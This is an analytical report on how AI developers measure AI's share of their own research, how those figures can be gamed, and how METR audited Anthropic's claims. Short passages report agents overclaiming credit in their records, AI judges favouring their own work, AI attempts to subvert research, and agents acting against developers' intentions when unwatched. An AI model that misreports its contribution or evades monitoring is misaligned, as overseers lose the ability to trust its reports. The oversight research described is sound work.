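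A company has even more freedom in how it categorizes work. If AI leads 26 of a company's 100 kinds of work and each kind counts equally, its share is 26%. Without any change in the work itself, splitting ten of the AI-led kinds in two raises the share to 33% (36 of 110), while merging all 26 into pairs lowers it to 15% (13 of 87).

A company that chooses which week to report can pick a flattering one. If safety's share of compute averages 6% and typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from week to week, the highest week of the year will be around 9%. Anthropic published its safety share for one week in July. Naming the week in advance, or publishing every week's figure, would remove any suspicion of cherry-picking.

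The choice of cases can also skew a figure. In one Anthropic study, models proposed a better next research step than the human had taken 64% of the time. According to Tom's Hardware, the company chose the study's 129 moments because the human's decision had room for improvement. If such moments made up a fifth of all research decisions and the models did better in only 30% of the others, they would do better in 37% overall. Anthropic disclosed how it chose the moments, so this isn't false reporting, but a reader who sees only the 64% could easily overestimate how often models do better.

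A company could make its recent acceleration look larger by understating its earlier progress. METR raised this possibility about its own estimate for Anthropic, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación (2026).

### When a model rates its own contribution

Anthropic acknowledges another problem with its index. Its own models rate how much of the work Claude did, and those models may share Claude's errors.

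An agent might record that it found the cause of a failed training run when a researcher had told it where to look. A judge that reads only the agent's record will give the agent too much credit. Suppose this happens in 100 of 1,000 tasks. A judge that catches 80% of these errors misses 20. If the judge makes the same mistake as the agent in 50 of them and catches 80% of the other 50, it misses 60.

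There is some evidence that models favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. But those models were judging quality, and models may be less biased when working out who did a task.

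Anthropic compares the model's ratings with those of its staff. This is a useful check if the staff remember doing the work or look at the original files. If they rely on the agent's summary, they will probably make the same mistake as the judge.

A developer could test the judge for bias by swapping the names in a sample of records, so that the agent's actions appear under the researcher's name and vice versa. If the researcher did most of the original task, a fair judge should now give the AI a high rating. If the rating stays low, the judge is relying on something other than who did what. The developer could also use a judge from another company. If that judge is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the records can stay in-house. It might still make some of the same mistakes as Claude because developers train their models on similar data.

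### Which remedies work

Publishing definitions in advance makes it harder for a company to choose the most flattering one after seeing the data. The company should also commit to publication dates, or it could wait for a good month to report. Neither commitment stops staff from gaming the measure, and a detailed definition may make that easier.

A company that freezes its basket of work, as Anthropic has done, can't split or merge categories between reports. But it could still have chosen favourable categories at the start, and raters could become more generous over time.

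Paired measures work best when it is hard to move both in the desired direction. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its research output increase, which would be more worrying than either trend alone. Pairing agent-hours with tokens would expose idle agents, but staff could give those agents pointless work. An extra $1,000 of tokens a day for each of 500 researchers would come to $500,000 a day at list prices, which a company seeking billions from investors might be willing to spend. It would be much harder to fake the number of new methods that still save compute when an independent team retests them at larger scale.

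Raw logs let an auditor recalculate a figure under a different definition. They also make false figures riskier to publish. If a company reports that AI leads 26% of its work and the true share is 20%, an auditor who rated about 400 randomly chosen tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor has to choose the sample and confirm that the logs are complete, because the company could otherwise leave out sessions that would lower its figure.

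Developers may show evidence to an auditor but withhold it from the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. A company has little reason to exaggerate for investors who never see its individual figure, but it would still have a reason to understate its automation to the government.

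Legal liability can deter false claims about AI. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about how they used AI. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, though this might not cover an inflated count of agent-workdays.

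Liability for false claims deters misreporting only if the claims are precise enough to disprove. A court could check a claim that AI wrote 80% of merged lines against the code repository, but it would find it much harder to disprove a claim that AI "drives" a quarter of the research.

### What happened with vehicle emissions tests

Carmakers have exploited the rules of emissions tests and also broken them. Europe's old laboratory test for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide gave manufacturers a lot of freedom over details such as tyres and temperature. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, the gap between new cars' real and official carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 40% in the mid-2010s. Much of this came from legal choices about how to run the test.

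Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that recognised laboratory tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure emissions while driving. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015, pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, and paid billions of dollars in penalties.

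The European Union then added a road test for new models in 2017. Roadside measurements later showed much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars that had to pass it. A new laboratory test also narrowed the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions, but the ICCT found that among cars in Germany the gap grew again, from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. The EU now requires new cars to record how much fuel they use.

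The equivalent for AI research would be an auditor who examines ordinary work on days the company doesn't choose, using logs the company has to keep. This could work well for agent-hours, code and the share of work that AI leads, but would work less well for M because logs don't record it.

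## Comparing figures across developers

Readers couldn't rank the companies by their published figures even if every developer reported honestly, because each figure measures something different. The table covers eight figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The last two come from Google DeepMind's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

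| Figure | Unit | Whose work | Tools | Period | Counted or rated by | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Running time | Research organisation, including support staff | Most coding-agent use | Mid-August 2026 | Usage logs | How useful the hours were |
| OpenAI: people stepped in on over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Tasks | Research organisation | Coding agents | January to July 2026 | AI classifier | Tasks with uncertain outcomes |
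| Anthropic: over 80% of code | Lines merged into production | Whole company | Claude | May 2026 | Attribution software | One-off scripts and experimental code |
| Anthropic: AI leads 26% of research work | Work on a fixed list of 542 kinds | A sample of staff | Claude | August 2026 | Claude models, checked against staff | Work missing from internal records |
| Anthropic: 30,000 agents | Agents at work at one time | Research and engineering | One internal platform | August 2026 | Platform records | Agents on other platforms |
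| Google: 75% of new code | Not given | Whole company | Mainly Gemini | April 2026 | Not given | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind: over 75% of code | Production code | Google DeepMind | Unclear | Autumn 2026 | Unclear | Code outside production |
| Google DeepMind: 11.9% of changes fully delegated to agents | Pull requests | Google DeepMind | Coding agents | September 2026 | Unclear | Work other than code changes |

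Anthropic's 80% and Google's 75% are hard to compare because Anthropic counts lines, while Google gave no unit, and Google's earlier shares depended heavily on whether it counted pasted text. Google's company-wide figure also covers many teams that do no AI research, so its match with Google DeepMind's figure may be a coincidence. Meta's target for early 2026 used another unit, the share of engineers who have AI write most of their code.

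The figures also don't show which company has automated more, even though Anthropic's 26% is about twice Google DeepMind's 11.9%. Work can count as level 4 at Anthropic even if a person corrected the agent along the way, whereas Google DeepMind counts only changes that staff handed over completely. (Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* describes them a little more loosely, as changes with very little human intervention.) This stricter test lowers Google DeepMind's figure, because some of the other 88% would probably qualify as level 4. But the figure covers only code, which AI does better than most research work, and this narrower scope raises it.

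Measures of progress are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind tracks Gemini on an internal index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. The later rate is about 1.3 times the earlier one, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Infobae reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

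METR split the trend six months earlier, at October 2025, and the choice of date affects the result. If a company began to improve 1.9 times as fast that October, then compared its pace since April 2026 with its average over the two years before April, it would report a speedup of only about 1.55x, because the baseline would already include six fast months.

The explanations differ too. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that number. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole, based on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. It attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute. Six weeks later, its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He may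 have had newer evidence, since three of the four Gemini 4 models came out in October and November.

### Differences that a shared definition wouldn't remove

Even if every developer rated its work in the same way, differences in their mix of staff would still affect the results. If AI leads 60% of engineers' work and 20% of scientists' work everywhere, a company with 80% engineers and 20% scientists would report 52%, while one with 40% engineers and 60% scientists would report 36%. Both would report 44% if they applied their rates to a standard mix of 60% engineers and 40% scientists. Demographers make the same adjustment when they compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations.

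A company's codebase also affects how much it gains from AI. In He and colleagues' study, programmers gained much less from AI in old code repositories than in new ones, and Google has far more old code than Anthropic. But old code also creates jobs that suit agents, such as complex migrations, which a young company may not have to do. Google's engineers and agents finished one such migration six times faster than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*.

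The Decoder reports that some Google DeepMind staff may also use Anthropic's Claude Code. A count that covered only Gemini could therefore miss part of Google DeepMind's automation.

Product work is hard to separate from research when the same people do both. An engineer who makes a model cheaper to run helps both customers and every researcher who uses agents. Google can report on Google DeepMind separately, but a smaller company may have no clear division between research and product work.

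Companies with more chips per researcher can run more experiments and more agents without having better tools. Companies may also allocate compute differently. At Google DeepMind, agents directly control part of the compute set aside for Gemini and use it to run experiments, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). At another company, an agent might launch the same experiment from a researcher's account. Google DeepMind could easily record the chips as agent compute, while the other company records them as experimental compute.

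Developers can also differ in how long their staff use new models before release. If one company's staff use each model for a month before release and another's use it for six, comparing their public models may miss a five-month difference in the tools their researchers have. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a video about Argon that the company would be a couple of models further on by the time people saw it.

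### What readers can compare

Comparing one developer's figures over time is safest, because constant errors cancel out. If Anthropic's software always misses a tenth of Claude's lines, the measured percentage growth will still be correct. This works only while the company keeps the metric's definition and coverage the same.

Comparing growth between developers is riskier. Google DeepMind's share of fully delegated changes rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, a 1.6-fold increase in five months. Anthropic's share of AI-led work rose more than 26-fold in six months, but much of that gap exists because Anthropic's figure started near zero.

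Ratings on a shared task list could be compared more directly, but only if the raters apply the same standard. Even Anthropic's staff often disagreed about the levels, and staff at different companies would probably disagree more. To measure the difference, two developers could exchange 50 task records, with confidential details removed, and have both sets of raters score them all. If one set averaged 3.4 and the other 3.0 on these records, a gap of about 0.4 between the companies' published averages could come from the raters' different standards.

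Totals need a denominator, and the choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 | 2,000 |
| Research chips, all of one kind | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Agent-workdays per day | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent-workdays per researcher | 8 | 5 |
| Agent-workdays per 1,000 chips | 40 | 50 |

A is ahead per researcher, but B is ahead per chip. The reason is that A has 200 chips for each researcher and B has 100:

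agent-workdays per researcher = agent-workdays per chip × chips per researcher

Multiplying the figure per chip by the number of chips per researcher gives the figure per researcher, which is 0.04 × 200 = 8 for company A and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for company B. The figure per researcher is better for judging how much agent activity each person has to oversee, and the figure per chip for judging how intensively a company uses its hardware for agents. Neither shows whose research is faster. If A lost 100 of its 500 researchers and kept all its agents, its figure per researcher would rise from 8 to 10 even if its research slowed down.

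### Proposals for common standards

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements. Anthropic also considers compute one of the easiest research inputs to verify, which would help if developers agreed to limit their pace. OpenAI said in September that it wanted to help the field "move toward shared standards of measurement", but didn't propose a common unit at the time.

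Epoch AI hopes that developers will use its task list as a common vocabulary, for example in the reports they publish with new models. The list is probably the best place to start, because no developer owns it and two have already used Epoch AI's work. But Anthropic used the levels and OpenAI the phases, so their results don't overlap. If Anthropic published its levels by phase and OpenAI rated a sample of work in each phase, readers could make a rough comparison for the first time.

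OpenAI later proposed a shared measure of the models themselves. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, where lower is better. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the recent model.

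Developers use different test data, as Pachocki acknowledges. They also divide text into tokens differently, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. For example, two models might predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Comparing models on the same data would still require an independent body to keep a secret test set and run every model on it.

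These details would matter a great deal if developers adopted Pachocki's other suggestion, a common limit on log-perplexity that nobody would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Unless the details were fixed, a company could stay within the limit by changing its tokenizer. Log-perplexity also doesn't measure how much AI contributed to the research. OpenAI attributes most of its steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research and compute, and a smaller part to automation.

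Chan and colleagues name four metrics that companies could report confidentially to governments: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how compute is divided, and capital share. Published industry totals could show a trend without exposing each company's figures, but they couldn't show which developer was ahead. If only three or four companies report, the totals might still reveal too much about the others, because each company can subtract its own figure from the total. No agency can add OpenAI's agent-hours to Anthropic's count of simultaneous agents until the companies agree on a unit.

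### How greenhouse-gas accounting did it

Companies that reported their greenhouse-gas emissions in the 1990s had similar trouble. In 1998, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development started the Greenhouse Gas Protocol to develop common rules. They published the first corporate standard in 2001 and revised it in 2004.

The standard has rules for which subsidiaries a company counts. It separates the company's direct emissions (scope 1) from those from generating the electricity it buys (scope 2) and those elsewhere in its supply chain (scope 3). Companies convert every gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, usually over 100 years. They also recalculate their starting year's emissions after buying or selling a large business, so that a sale doesn't look like a cut in emissions.

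AI developers could copy most of this. A company that moved 300 engineers into its research organisation, for instance, would recalculate its earlier per-researcher figures. Converting agent-hours into human work would be much harder. Scientists can estimate how much a tonne of methane warms the planet, but developers have no comparable rate for agent-hours.

The first usable rules took about three years, but the later steps took much longer, and worldwide accounting rules took 25 years. The Protocol's 2011 standard for supply chains states that it is designed only for tracking a company over time, not for comparing companies. Under new guidance in 2015, companies that buy renewable-energy certificates were to report two figures for electricity, one based on the local grid and one on their contracts. In 2023, the international accounting body for sustainability reporting built its climate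 standard on the Protocol.

### The case against standardizing early

If developers adopt a standard early, they could easily choose the wrong measure. In mid-2024, they might well have chosen the one Google used at the time, the share of characters that came from accepted AI suggestions. Coding agents have since made that measure obsolete.

Log-perplexity would have been misleading in a different way. Thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on it, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reasoning and other post-training. If developers had agreed in 2023 to track log-perplexity alone, they would have recorded almost no progress.

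Different measures can also reveal different problems. Anthropic's index covers work that people do without agents, while OpenAI's task data show how often agents fail. If both companies had to use the same method, readers would lose one of these measures, and every company would have the same number to game.

These are good reasons not to pick a single official measure yet, but they don't justify leaving out definitions. Developers could start now by publishing the unit, population, tools, period, rater and exclusions with each figure. This would take very little effort and wouldn't commit anyone to a unit that might soon be obsolete.

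A common standard could arrive after AI has taken over most of the research work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a standard that took as long to develop as the first greenhouse-gas rules would arrive in late 2029. Developers could then recalculate their earlier figures under the new rules only if they had kept their raw logs.

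## How outside assessors have tested developers' claims

An outsider with access to a developer's internal records can check its claims even without a common standard. METR has done this most extensively, at Anthropic. In May 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models weren't close to automating research, and in November it published its own estimate of how much faster the company's models were improving.

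According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for this work, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens. Developers have some leverage over METR because it needs continued access.

### The review of Anthropic's February risk report

Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and put the risk of a catastrophe from one of them automating research in any field at very low. The argument went roughly like this:

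1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so the model isn't close to automating dangerous research in those fields either.

Models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven said this was unlikely and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

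METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The most serious was that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

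The survey's wording may also have nudged staff towards low answers. Its title included ASL-4, the safety level in Anthropic's policy that the survey was meant to help rule in or out. The label above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could correct mistaken answers that were too high but not those that were too low. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

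One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, though it told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate count was 15 people who thought the chance was below 50% and one who hadn't said.

METR treated the sample size as a lesser problem. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 19% of the time. METR also wanted Anthropic to describe how much access the respondents had to the model and for how long.

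A bigger and better-worded survey would still depend on people's judgement. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged their own speedup badly, so METR doubted that Anthropic's staff could answer accurately. METR was especially sceptical when people who had barely used a model guessed what it could do with better software.

METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. It said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, and had not argued for its claim that AI research is an early proxy for research in other fields. METR thinks the claim is probably right, but Anthropic's survey would give no warning if a model could automate much of computer security research before it could replace a junior AI researcher.

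### METR's verdict and what Anthropic changed

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic didn't have those months of experience when it released the model, which is when a better survey would have mattered most.

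Anthropic also showed METR some unpublished material, including its scores on the capabilities index and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. METR found that this added meaningful evidence of lower risk, but that it still wasn't enough by itself.

On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review. One covered the existing risk report, and the other assumed changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, mainly an acknowledgement that one respondent had never directly answered. With that change, METR dropped its complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence. It kept its objections to the survey's answer options, framing and neglect of partial automation, because editing the report couldn't fix a survey that staff had already completed.

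Anthropic redacted nothing from this review, but the pilot arrangement allowed it to veto publication. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redaction in future.

METR also recommended evidence that might give earlier warning than a staff survey, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to research. By the autumn, Anthropic had given METR records of both.

### Eleven weeks of access

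METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The table groups the evidence that thezvi lists from METR's report and shows which question each kind of evidence can help answer.

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and agents' spending on them | Are the models improving faster than public releases suggest? |
| Training compute in each area | Do bigger training runs explain the change? |
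| Past improvements in algorithms, data use and inference | Are the methods improving faster, and where? |
| Headcount, and records crediting progress to particular staff | Does hiring explain the change? |
| Code, pull requests and spending on agents | How heavily do researchers use AI? |
| Surveys by team, documents on autonomous research and about 15 interviews | How has AI changed the work? |
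| Forecasts for a future model | Does Anthropic expect the pace to last? |

Most of these records don't appear in any developer's published metrics. Code counts and agent spending do, but they are among the least informative about the speed of progress.

METR and Anthropic agreed on the scope of the interviews in advance, leaving out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined a few requests for data. Two Anthropic researchers collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it also made METR partly dependent on Anthropic's view of its own data. Brinsa reports that METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

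### How METR reached its estimate

METR had no formula for combining its evidence into one number. It initially doubted it would find much acceleration, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute should make a large acceleration hard to achieve. This comes from uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

The benchmark scores instead suggested progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty widens the range to 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone therefore don't establish whether Anthropic sped up slightly or almost tripled its pace.

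METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders usually have only release dates, which don't exist for models a company keeps to itself. With internal dates, an assessor can put released and unreleased models on one timeline and see when a model could have started to help build its successor.

Finding the cause of the speedup was harder, even with training compute ruled out. One researcher said hiring was probably the largest factor, while another said AI lets colleagues try far more of the experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

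METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the benchmark figure of 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would by itself make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

METR considered the staff polls behind the 12x productivity figure very weak evidence, partly because people put so little effort into their answers, Infobae reports. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. The 12x was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. This doubling may be more meaningful than the 12x itself if staff were equally careless both times.

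Most of the team settled on an overall estimate of about 2x, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but some disagreed. The estimate's range of 1.3x to 3x is wider than the benchmark's confidence interval because it also allows for mistakes in the method.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* as tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR is less sure about messier work. It also said the estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the benchmark index has at times understated how much a model's real-world impact grew.

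### What METR concluded about risk

METR thinks there is a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. It looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and found none that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. AI still contributed mainly by assisting researchers, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

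On the same day, METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement that the speedup was below 2 was equally consistent with 1.97 and 1.2, and only someone who had read the private version could tell which was closer.

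### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..." METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also state its highest-level conclusions, but NDTV reports that the redactions limited how it could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

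The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others. On the rate of progress, readers can still see the benchmark trend, including the unreleased models. They can't rerun Anthropic's internal benchmarks, but they can test each model on public benchmarks once Anthropic releases it.

The public has far less information about the cause of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is behind most of the continuing acceleration. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi. Readers can therefore partly check that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but they have to trust METR on why, and on whether the pace will keep rising.

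Thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, since the team reached its conclusion after seeing all the evidence. However, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A careful reader who saw the redacted pages might well become more uncertain about the causes. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

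McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off that the company was still assessing, ETV Bharat reports. The argument that details would help competitors is much stronger for the causes of efficiency gains than for their rates. A competitor could learn a lot from a list of the methods that saved the most compute, but not much from a statement that total algorithmic efficiency improved 1.8 times as fast this year as last. Separate rates for pre-training and reinforcement learning would be a harder case, because competitors could see where the gains are.

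A second group could also read the full version under the same confidentiality rules and report whether it agrees. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one team's interpretation of it. Thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the material.

Outside assessors can draw only limited conclusions from the published figures alone. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's code figures to estimate researchers' output. METR labelled the result his own opinion and noted that others there disagreed. With inside access, METR could examine the models' progress directly.

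### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

By her summary, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly attributable to AI. METR's estimate of about 2x seems to meet both conditions, but its baseline may have been an unusually slow period rather than the fastest sustained rate. The result also depends on whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of the increase. If AI must account for all of it, 1.7x from AI would fall short,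 though either result is well within METR's uncertainty.

Cotra then estimates how much faster researchers must be working to produce the doubling. Better methods account for only part of overall progress, so she estimates that they must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and combine as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the current figure at perhaps 10x. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is far more useful than having ten times as many people.

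She notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x from the Slack polls. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. With METR's 80% share for AI, and half of past progress coming from compute, the same method gives about 6x before adjusting for harder problems. The choice of formula affects the result even more. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, unlimited labour would at most double the rate of algorithmic progress, and overall progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast. So either substitution is easier than that, or AI also helps in ways the formula leaves out, such as saving compute on experiments, or METR's central estimate is too high.

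thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation ratings and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with the research plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The ratings are a weaker basis for a forecast than they appear, because the share of work at a given level of automation can jump while AI improves steadily, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the rest.

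McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In its promised analysis, Anthropic will also report where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. If Anthropic includes its own estimate, with a range, of how much of the acceleration AI caused, readers will at least be able to compare it with METR's 80%.

### Assessments at other developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The exercise assessed whether agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

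In its spring assessment, METR could use the models and publish most of what mattered. In its November assessment, it saw the research records but didn't use the models, and most of the best evidence stayed private. A developer reveals little by letting an assessor describe how its agents behave, but its competitors most want records of which methods worked.

In August, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved and worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. Like the spring exercise, it examined what agents might do when people aren't watching closely. Neither measured how much agents speed up research, so they can't confirm or correct OpenAI's published figures on its own productivity.
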